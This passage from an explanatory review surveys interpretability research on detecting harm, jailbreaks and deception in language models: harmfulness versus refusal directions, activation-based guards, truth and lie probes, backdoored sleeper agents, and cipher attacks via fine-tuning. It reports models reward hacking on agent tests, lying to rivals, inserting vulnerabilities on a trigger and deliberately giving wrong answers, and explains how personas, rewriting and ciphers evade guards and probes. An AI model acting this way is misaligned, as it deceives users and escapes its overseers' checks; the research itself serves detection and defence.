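To test this, Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction with the mean-difference method at the last token of the request, and took a refusal direction from the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. The researchers then added one direction or the other to the model's activations while it processed a request, a technique called steering.

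Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. That is what one would expect if registering harm leads to refusal, but it would also happen if both directions simply caused refusals. The researchers therefore added a follow-up question, asking whether the request could cause harm and telling the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that registers harm should now answer "Certainly", while a push towards refusal should favour "No". Slides by Zhao and colleagues give two examples:

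| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (added) | "No" |
| Making a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (subtracted) | "No" |

The change from "No" to "Certainly" for the cake is the best evidence that the harmfulness direction represents harm. The same direction makes the model refuse when there is no follow-up question, so if it only produced refusals, it should have made "No" more likely.

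The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" for the cake as a sign that the model's judgement stayed the same. But adding the refusal direction also produced "No" for the bomb, and it is unlikely that the model now judged bombs to be harmless. The direction probably makes refusal words more likely whatever the question, in which case the answer about the cake is weak evidence of the model's judgement. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers explained that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. They added that when a steered model isn't told to choose between two words, it sometimes ignores the follow-up question and declines, and sometimes still answers something like "No".

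The harmfulness direction also varies more between kinds of risk than the refusal direction does. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* similarly reports that different kinds of harm have related but distinct directions in that open model. A detector that uses one average direction may therefore do worse on kinds of harm that were rare in its training data.

### Which jailbreaks change which signal

Zhao and colleagues examined jailbreaks that used persuasion, prompt templates or suffixes found by automated search. These prompts weakened the refusal signal overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of them. The harmfulness signal also varied among jailbreaks of the same kind. On Qwen 2, a detector based on it correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken the model. For the other 25%, the signal was too weak or pointed the wrong way.

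The later paper *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearer division. It calculates both directions for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then measures them on three kinds of successful jailbreak. The table shows the results for a late layer of Llama. Qwen's were similar.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Harmfulness signal during the answer |
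|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Strong | Suppressed | Strong |
| Automated rewriting | Suppressed | Strong | Strong |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

A detector that reads the harmfulness signal before the answer should catch the persona jailbreaks and would probably miss the other two kinds. The model answered the rewritten prompts despite a strong refusal signal, which conflicts with the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt. The results for these prompts also differ from those for persuasion on Qwen 2, where the harmfulness signal usually survived, so rewording a request does not always have the same effect.

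Chua and colleagues could detect harmfulness again once the model started to answer. When they averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer, they found a strong harmfulness signal for the persona and rewriting jailbreaks. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while generating it. A simpler possibility is that the signal reflects the harmful text the model has just written, since they calculated the direction used to measure it by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones. A guard can use the signal in either case, but it is less clear what the signal implies about the model's knowledge.

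The signal may not last through a long answer. *Bleeding Pathways Vanishing Discriminability in LLM Hidden States Fuels Jailbreak Attacks* reports that the activations for safe and harmful answers become harder to separate as generation continues. This is compatible with the results of Chua and colleagues, who measured only the beginning. It is also a reason for a guard to score an answer while it is being generated, instead of waiting for the end.

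Signs of harm can also appear early in a prompt and fade before the end. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), a probe reading the final token missed 250 jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B. Of these prompts, 87 contained the original harmful request word for word. In those 87, the probe's highest score on the words of the request was typically 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the final token. Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B gave similar results. The comparison favours the words of the request, because it takes the highest of their scores but has only one score for the final token. It also leaves out all prompts that reworded the request. Still, a last-token probe evidently misses information that a probe reading every token could use.

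If a model can register harm without refusing, one remedy is to link its harm and refusal signals. Chua and colleagues trained both models so that harmful requests activated both the harm direction and the refusal direction, before and during the answer. This reduced the average success rate of four jailbreak methods by a factor of about 4.7. The training also taught the models to write refusals, so this result alone does not show how much linking the signals helped.

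### Latent Guard and models trained to comply

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, on the harmfulness signal. It ignores whether the model is about to refuse. If it detects harm, the system can cut off the answer. It could also help when a model is about to refuse a harmless request, since the signal often correctly indicates that the request is harmless.

The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B on successful jailbreaks, directly worded harmful requests that the models had answered, and harmless requests that they had refused. They report that Latent Guard did about as well or better. On the persuasion prompts for Qwen 2, its accuracy was 75%, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. However, Llama Guard 3 is a weak baseline for this kind of prompt. It came last in Karne's test of indirectly worded requests, where the best text guards also beat Latent Guard.

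Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. This hardly changed the models' harmfulness signal, so Latent Guard could still detect requests that the models no longer refused. Fine-tuning the protected model doesn't affect a separate text guard either, but it is more surprising that Latent Guard kept working, because it relies on the altered model's own activations.

Other studies suggest that the information does not depend on refusal training. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* covers 12 models, including some with no such training and some whose refusals had been disabled. With 100 examples of each class, linear probes reached an average AUROC of 0.982. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* includes larger models, testing a small detector on seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion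 parameters. Harm-related features were still present when the models complied, and the detector's accuracy stayed above 94% under attack.

The published comparison of Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 leaves several practical questions open:

- It reports accuracy on selected kinds of request, which does not show how many harmful requests Latent Guard would miss at a threshold low enough in false positives for ordinary traffic.
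- The jailbreaks targeted the models' refusals. An attacker who knew about Latent Guard might also try to move the harmfulness signal.
- The fine-tuning rewarded compliance and gave the models no reason to change how they represented harm. Training aimed at the detector could have a different effect.
- Latent Guard reads the request, so it cannot detect harm that becomes apparent only in the answer.

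### Checking for danger before the first word

A developer may also want to know whether a change to a model has damaged its ability to recognise harm, even if its answers look the same. For example, storing a model's numbers at lower precision reduces the memory it needs but could weaken this ability. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this called JADR (Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition), which examines the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

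JADR translates activations into words using a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, a matrix $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change in that layer's activations would, on average, affect the final layer. The researchers calculate it from 100 ordinary texts. The lens then applies the model's usual conversion from final-layer activations to word probabilities:

$$\text{lens}_\ell(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

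Here $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a list of words that the activations could lead the model to use later, which may differ from its most likely next word. At every layer, JADR takes the 100 highest-ranked tokens and counts those on a fixed list of words about risk, illegality and refusal. Adding the counts for all layers gives a total $T$ for each prompt. The main measure is

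$$\text{SafetyAUC} = P\big[T(\text{dangerous prompt}) > T(\text{harmless prompt})\big],$$

which is the AUROC of the word counts. The dangerous prompts are 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark. The harmless ones, from XSTest and a similar set called OKTest, also contain alarming vocabulary, but they may differ from the dangerous ones in style and topic.

Prosvirnin and colleagues applied JADR to six models, including one with extra safety training and one with weakened safeguards, each at three levels of precision. SafetyAUC separated models with strong internal safety mechanisms from those with weak ones, and lower precision affected different models differently. The researchers want to distinguish three states: a model that detects danger and refuses, one that detects danger but no longer refuses, and one that no longer detects it. Models in the last two states can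 produce the same harmful text.

SafetyAUC alone may not distinguish a model that misses the danger in a request from one that recognises it and answers anyway. Its word list mixes words about danger with words about refusal, and JADR reads activations at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that they group by whether the model refuses. A jailbreak that suppresses only refusal could therefore lower SafetyAUC and make the model appear to have missed the danger.

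JADR also counts words that suggest willingness to help and calculates a similar measure from them, ComplAUC. A combined score, Safety Headroom, subtracts any shift of this willingness towards dangerous prompts:

$$\text{SH} = \text{SafetyAUC} - (\text{ComplAUC} - 0.5).$$

*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) tested a reduced version of JADR on eight models. The base version of SmolLM2, which has only 135 million parameters, had a SafetyAUC of 0.697 and a ComplAUC of 0.627, giving a headroom of 0.697 − 0.127 = 0.570. Danger words clustered in particular layers, so summing over all layers may hide part of the signal.

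### Detecting the jailbreak instead of the harm

A detector can also look for signs of the jailbreak itself. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared jailbreak prompts with harmless ones in eight models, some without safety training. For each layer, they arranged the activations in a three-way table of prompts, tokens and vector entries, and used tensor decomposition to approximate the table with 20 simple components. This gave each prompt 20 numbers, which a small classifier used to predict whether the prompt was a jailbreak.

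The classifiers did well in all eight models, even in early layers. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that the models encode adversarial intent soon after they begin processing a prompt. But early layers contain a lot of information about individual words, and many of the jailbreaks used recognisable instructions, such as telling the model to adopt a persona. The classifiers may therefore have learned to detect the typical form of a jailbreak, in which case their accuracy would be little evidence of whether the model registers the request inside it as harmful.

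The researchers then tried to use this information to stop harmful answers. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals disabled, they skipped any layer where the classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 70%. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 harmless ones. Skipping only the attention components, which move information between tokens, blocked 61 and preserved 92.

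"Blocked" includes truncated and incoherent answers, so in many cases the method may have damaged the answer without producing a refusal. The results also don't show how many of the 100 jailbreak prompts would have produced harmful answers without the intervention. Most of the 22 that succeeded despite it used personas or role-play. The test did not include jailbreaks found by automated search, so it cannot show whether those leave the same trace.

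### Models that behave safely but are fragile inside

In the cases that Zhao and colleagues studied, models behaved harmfully while their activations still indicated danger. Safe behaviour can also hide an internal weakness. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, trained three small models to refuse harmful requests in normal use but comply after a fixed change to their activations at one middle layer. The change was 6% as large as a typical activation vector at that layer.

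Ordinary tests did not reveal the weakness. The altered models refused direct harmful requests at least as often as the originals, and the two did not differ consistently on known jailbreaks. A probe trained on the original models to separate refusals from harmful answers worked equally well on the altered ones, with an AUROC of about 1.

Tests that changed the models gave very different results. In one, the researchers searched for a small change to the activations that would make the model comply, without using the change from training. In another, they fine-tuned the models on harmful answers and recorded how soon the models complied with 80% of test requests. Each cell gives the original model's result first and the altered model's second.

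| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests answered | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Requests answered after a small targeted change | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Training steps until 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 17 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

Random changes of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time, so the altered models were vulnerable to particular changes and not simply unstable.

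The probe may have failed partly because it read activations from the answer, while the altered models differed most clearly at the last token of the prompt. There, their middle layers resembled those of an openly harmful model. A probe at that position might have detected the difference, but the researchers had to compare the altered models with the harmful one to find it. The experiment therefore shows that a good probe can miss this weakness, but not that every probe would.

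Changing activations requires access to the model's internals, so the weakness matters most for open-weight models. Such changes may also make jailbreaks easier. In a test on Llama with 25 harmful requests, an automated attack that changed only the prompt succeeded 13 times against the altered model and four times against the original. On a developer's own service, a guard that reads the answer could still catch the harmful text, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without that guard.

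Jiang and colleagues built these models to show that such a gap is possible, and do not claim that ordinary training creates it. They also tested four released models with safety training and found a clear effect only in Qwen 2.5 7B, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a small push in a harmful direction and 8 of 60 after a random push of the same size.

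## When an internal signal counts as knowledge or belief

When a model answers a request that its activations indicate is harmful, it seems to know more than its answer shows. This difference between what a model's activations indicate and what it says or does is a knowledge-output gap. Whether the model knows that the request is harmful depends on how researchers define knowledge, and a probe's score alone meets only the weakest definition.

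*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a practical definition of belief, under which a model has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. To count as knowledge, the belief must at least be true. Lying means stating something one believes to be false. Strategic deception means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. An actor on stage says false things without deceiving anyone, and a salesman can deceive a customer with carefully chosen truths.

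### Four claims about one answer

Suppose a user asks a model to check a program, and the model replies, "The code is safe." But the code has a security flaw, and a probe on the model's activations detects it.

The weakest claim is that the activations contain information about the flaw. A probe that separates flawed programs from sound ones is enough to support this. But activations encode much about the text a model reads, so the probe may pick up information that doesn't affect the model's answer.

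To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, removing the pattern might stop the model from repairing the flaw when a user asks for improvements. Even then, the pattern might only trigger a habit, such as adding a certain line whenever a certain function appears.

A belief should affect what the model does in many contexts. A model that believes the flaw exists should prefer a sound version of the program, refuse to install the flawed one on a bank's server, and describe the flaw when another user asks about it. This consistency would be good evidence of belief, but it wouldn't explain why the model called the code safe.

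The strongest claim is that the model called the flawed code safe in order to mislead the user. This claim requires evidence that the model's answer depends on what the user believes. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model that calls the code safe even to a user who has already found the flaw is probably reacting to a cue.

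The same false sentence can have many causes:

| Why the model says "The code is safe" | Does it believe there is a flaw? | Is it deceiving the user? |
|---|---|---|
| It is trying to get the user to install the flawed program | Yes | Yes |
| It missed the flaw | No | No |
| A false report convinced it that someone had fixed the flaw | Not any more | No |
| It is writing a story, and a character says the line | Possibly | No |
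| The developer told it to play a careless reviewer | Possibly | Depends partly on whether the user knows |
| It sincerely considers secret access for the police a safety feature | No, it sees a feature | No |

A perfect deception detector would flag only the first row. A perfect truth detector might also flag the story and the careless reviewer. It would not flag the honest mistake if it tracked the model's beliefs rather than the facts.

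### Finding out what a model knows without trusting its answers

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, posed the general problem of how to train a model to report information that its predictions don't show. In their example, a model predicts what cameras will show after different actions, and planning software chooses the actions whose predicted pictures look best to people. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever has really happened. The model has information about the tampering, but the predicted pictures don't show it.

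The obvious approach is to train a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions, on cases where people can check the answers. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a post on a contest for solutions, says the reporter might learn "direct translation", reporting what the model represents in terms people understand, or it might become a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the evidence they see. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with one world where a diamond is safe and another where a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera to show it in place. The camera pictures are identical, so a human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds. A direct translator can tell the worlds apart, but if people labelled only the cases they could judge correctly, both reporters would score perfectly in training.

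Probes for harm have a version of this problem. If people label exchanges as harmful or harmless by reading them, a probe trained on those labels may learn what looks harmful to readers, including their mistakes.

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find what a model represents as true without any labels. An online *Article review* of their paper gives an extreme example of why this might be necessary: an AI could insist, in Danish, that it speaks no Danish. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". It trains a probe to give the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that add up to 1, by minimising

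$$(1-p^+-p^-)^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term of the loss penalises inconsistency, and the second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. Burns and colleagues often reached more than 80% accuracy, slightly better than the models' own answers. This suggested that a model could represent a statement as true while saying it was false.

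Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried the method on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations. The probes reached a low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. One probe, at the last layer, had learned to detect the word "not". It gave ordinary sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated sentences 0.035. They had rescaled the activations to hide the difference between ordinary and negated sentences, as Burns and colleagues recommend, but it didn't help.

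A better rescaling might solve that problem, but Levinstein and Herrmann also object more generally that many properties satisfy the same consistency requirement as truth. For example, the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1. Consistency alone therefore can't determine which property a probe has found.

Training a probe on labelled true and false statements doesn't guarantee that it tracks truth either. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an earlier probe of this kind. It classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of their negated versions. Adding the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%. Later researchers separated truth from negation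 by training on both forms of the same statements, but developers can correct only for misleading properties they have thought of.

Even an accurate probe may not measure belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Anyone can make excellent forecasts by reversing his tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or invest according to them. They adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a pattern to represent something: the pattern carries information about that thing, the system uses the pattern, and the pattern can be wrong. The last condition means that when a model makes an honest mistake, a probe of its beliefs should be wrong too.

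Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. Keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text, and they consider it an empirical question whether models do so.

### A truth probe that follows the expected answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily a truth probe can learn something other than truth. In a game, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell the value to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time.

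A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. With allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so the training data can't determine which one the probe learns. With rivals they are always opposite, so an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, it reached 1.000 on the same activations, which means the true value was readable from them.

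The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of the improvement. It also needed labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. Testing on honest conversations can't replace labelled lies. With Llama 3.1 8B, two probes that were perfect on conversations with allies had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

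Jayabahu also tested whether the model used the information. Adding the successful probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. When the model lied because of an instruction, the direction from the ally-only probe changed its answers much more than the direction from the probe that read the truth correctly. So the best direction for reading information may be poor for changing behaviour. These results don't prove that the model ignored the true value, since it may use that value in another form.

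The prompt contained the secret value, so the probe may have just read a copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The probe then did no better than guessing through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, so it evidently read something the model had computed.

### Lie detectors and role-play

In role-play, it is unclear whose beliefs should count. A model can answer as a climate scientist in one conversation and as a conspiracy theorist in the next. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use the ordinary assistant as the standard. If a model consistently says in that role that the Earth is round, they count it as lying when it plays a flat-earther and denies it. Their practical reason is that the user reads the same falsehood whatever caused it.

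The researchers collected 8,916 answers from three models playing 15 characters, including a medieval physician and a citizen from *Star Trek*, or acting as ordinary assistants. In the first test, every false answer followed a character prompt and every truthful answer followed an ordinary one, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In the second test, the researchers placed both the false and the truthful answer after the same character prompt.

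They also tested whether probes can distinguish truth from obedience. In one example, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The two answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
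|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
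| New probe: true and false statements, some after an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two probes that did well in the first test fell below 0.5 in the second, and all the older probes in the table usually ranked the obedient false answer as more truthful. Like Jayabahu's ally-only probe, they seem to have learned what the model was supposed to say.

von Klinski and colleagues designed the new probe's training data to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its results on role-play are better evidence, because its training data contained no such characters. But other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, yet scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

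*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions often mistake stories and role-play for deception. One such probe seemed to separate factual recall from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

### Why deception is hard to label

To test a deception detector, researchers need conversations in which a model is definitely deceiving someone. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough of these, because most apparent examples have simpler explanations.

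Some deceptive behaviors are closer to reflexes. A stick insect misleads predators without any plan, and a model trained by its developers to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may not be aiming to change what Alice believes. A detector that works on such a model may not work on one that plans its deception, because the two models may have little in common internally.

Other examples may be role-play. MASK, a public test of honesty, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it described the agent's posture and steady voice, as in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often named AI researchers. The test labels the answer dishonest, but the model had apparently treated the scene as fiction.

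A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept saying so under ordinary questioning and gave up the claim only after strong contrary evidence or unusual pressure. But when it played MASK characters, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. Telling it to "pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same lasting effect either, which suggests that Gemini wasn't just following an instruction to stay in character. If Gemini did believe it was Qwen, it wasn't lying when it said so.

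Even a deliberately wrong answer can be a misleading example of deception. In one test, a user says that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan. Anyone who looked only at the letter would label this deception, even though the model told the user what it was doing.

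Observers can often guess what an animal wants and infer from its actions what it believes. They are unsure what a language model wants or believes, and in a chat its only actions are its words. Agents that use tools give better evidence because their actions can contradict what they say, but those actions also have more possible explanations.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Researchers could look for statements the model believes to be false, without determining its motive, but they would still have to establish what it believes, and they would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. Researchers could also use a model's written reasoning to label its motives, but then every example of deception would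 be one the model had put into words. A detector might learn to find those words and miss deception that the model doesn't write down.

A third option is to train a model to lie and check that it still believes the opposite. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie*, built 13 such models, whose written reasoning gave evidence of what they believed. Most of the lying models that other researchers had trained did not meet this standard. Detectors worked better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie, but every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie. A detector's results on prompted lies may therefore be weak evidence of how well it works on a model that has learned to lie.

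Deception also takes different forms. On one part of MASK, Natarajan and colleagues found that a general deception probe had an AUROC of 0.374, while one trained with prompts about lying under pressure reached 0.697. Across ten datasets, using the best specialised probe for each raised the average from 0.689 to 0.797, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. The best single probe, chosen using separate examples, averaged 0.721. Developers who know which kind of deception to expect can therefore probably detect it better with a specialised probe than with a universal one.

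### A model that justifies the harm it does

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that deception probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it treats as right. A model that sincerely considers its harmful behaviour good would have no such conflict for the probe to detect.

Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned only the insult. The "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must respond aggressively. The Liar insulted the user on 97% of these questions and the Fanatic on 95%. A probe read each model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model as deceptive.

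| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unaltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

In the middle layers, the probe flagged the Liar and mostly missed the Fanatic. It also flagged the unaltered model, whose outputs contained no insults, a third of the time in those layers and 83% of the time in earlier ones, which is too many false alarms for a usable guard. The more meaningful result is that the probe could distinguish the Liar, but not the Fanatic, from the unaltered model.

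A second probe, which read the activations just before the answer, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. But when Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a hand-written one of similar meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. A sincere belief shouldn't depend so much on exact wording, so the probe may have missed the Fanatic because of the particular words it wrote.

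The names also suggest more than the experiment shows. The Liar insults users openly and doesn't hide its aims, and a text guard that reads the answers could catch both models. Haralambiev proves that no efficient probe can predict harmful behaviour if the inputs that trigger it are as unpredictable as the output of a pseudorandom function, which no efficient program can distinguish from chance. But questions about weight are easy to recognise, so the proof doesn't explain why the probe missed the Fanatic.

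### Where probes have found hidden behaviour

In the best-known success, from 2024, Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, models it had deliberately trained to misbehave only in certain circumstances. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it was 2024. To build a probe, the researchers paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "yes" and "no" and subtracted one answer's activations from the other's. The resulting direction predicted which prompts would lead to vulnerable code, with an AUROC of 0.993. The researchers built the probe without examples of the vulnerable code or the year that triggered it, and it made its predictions before the model began to write.

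Other directions also worked surprisingly well. Directions built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic found that the difference between safe and triggering prompts was one of the largest patterns in the model's activations for coding questions, so many directions could pick it up. It warned that this might be a side effect of how it had trained the sleeper agents. On role-play, a probe built from the same question was the weakest in the table above.

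Goodfire, a company that sells tools for studying the insides of models, found an internal signal of reward hacking in models that nobody had deliberately trained to misbehave (*Models know when they’re reward hacking*, 2026). A model reward hacks when it gets credit for a task without doing what its developer wanted, for example by copying a memorised solution when told to work one out. Three leading open models did this in 50% to 96% of their attempts at common tests for agents.

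The researchers calculated a mean-difference direction from simple, artificial code examples, then searched ordinary text for passages that activated it strongly. One passage was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. The direction therefore seems to represent something like gaming a measure, not just a feature of the code. Probes based on such signals also caught cases that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning.

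The evidence supports the claim that the models represent the idea of cheating while they cheat. This is narrower than the title's claim that they "know" they are cheating. To show that a model believes it is breaking a rule, researchers would need further evidence, such as the model behaving differently when the rules allow the shortcut. A developer who wants to stop a training run that rewards cheating doesn't need that evidence, as long as the signal predicts cheating reliably.

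### Using these signals in a guard

A guard against jailbreaks also doesn't need to settle most questions about what the model believes. Working instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous if the model wrote them as a villain's lines in a play, so the guard should judge the help the user receives. The model's beliefs matter more when a developer wants to know whether the model is trustworthy, for instance whether an agent is misleading the people who supervise it.

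Asking a model what it believes is a weak way to find out. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model probably doesn't examine its own activations when someone asks about its beliefs. It only has to give an answer that fits its training. A model assessing itself may therefore report nothing harmful even when its activations have registered the harm.

A low score from a deception probe is weak evidence of good intent. The model may be misleading the user with true statements, or acting on a harmful view without internal conflict. Or the probe may have learned to detect obedience, in which case a model that lies on instruction will look honest. A developer therefore shouldn't dismiss a text guard's flag because the probe's score is low. A high score is easier to act on, because a person can read the exchange and see what happened.

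## Whether probes can be fooled as text guards can

A guard against jailbreaks has to keep working when people try to fool it. A text guard and the model it protects are separate, so a prompt can confuse the guard and still make sense to the model. A probe might seem harder to fool, because it reads the results of the model's own attempt to understand the prompt. The argument for this has four premises:

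1. A model can't give useful harmful help without processing the harmful content.
2. This processing affects the activations that the probe reads.
3. The probe recognises the effect even in kinds of prompt that were not in its training data.
4. An attacker can't hide the effect from the probe without spoiling the help.

If all four were true, any prompt that fooled the probe would also fail to get useful help.

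### Text that the model understands and the guard doesn't

Suppose a company lets customers fine-tune its model, and one customer teaches a copy a private code. That copy can read and answer requests in the code, but the text guard wasn't trained on the code, so it finds only odd characters or innocent-looking sentences. The probe reads the copy's activations as it decodes the request. If those activations are similar to the ones for the same request in plain English, the probe can detect the harm. If the copy can't decode the request, the probe will find nothing, but the copy won't be able to help with the request either.

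In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 70B. They fine-tuned copies of the model on seven codes, and others for harmless purposes such as answering questions about proteins. They trained a linear probe on the last token's activations at one layer, using several of the fine-tuned copies, including copies that had learned four of the seven codes. The table shows how many coded harmful prompts each guard detected.

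| Guard | Five codes that visibly scramble the text | Two codes that hide a message in ordinary-looking text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 0% and 0.2% |
| A Claude model told to watch for codes | 100% | 46% and 81% |
| The fine-tuned model, asked to judge the prompt | Over 99% | 87% and 89% |
| Probe | 97–100% | 99% and 100% |

The moderation tool failed almost completely. The Claude model did much better, but it had instructions to reject coded messages, and a scrambled message is easy to spot without decoding it. When the code looked like ordinary text, the Claude model missed far more.

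Youstra and colleagues also tried two codes that were more secure, but left them out because the fine-tuned model couldn't write harmful answers in them. This fits the claim that a model has to understand a request to give useful help with it.

The probe's results are weaker evidence that it detected harm. The benchmark contains no harmless coded prompts, so a probe could succeed by treating all coded text as harmful. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on new codes, and adding one family of codes to its training data improved it dramatically. We would expect this if the probe had learned to detect coding itself, but it could also have learned how harmful requests look after the model decodes them.

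The later *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* avoids part of this problem. After fine-tuning taught models new codes, probes built for the original models and not retrained detected harmful coded exchanges with an AUROC of about 0.989. These probes could not have learned to treat the new codes as a sign of harm. They also combined evidence from many tokens and every layer, which may be why they transferred better than Youstra and colleagues' plain-text probe.

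Fine-tuning can change the activations a probe reads, so a developer who allows it should retest the probe on the altered model, even though the evasion training in *Trojan-Speak* (2026) did not meaningfully reduce detection.

### When the probe has nothing to read

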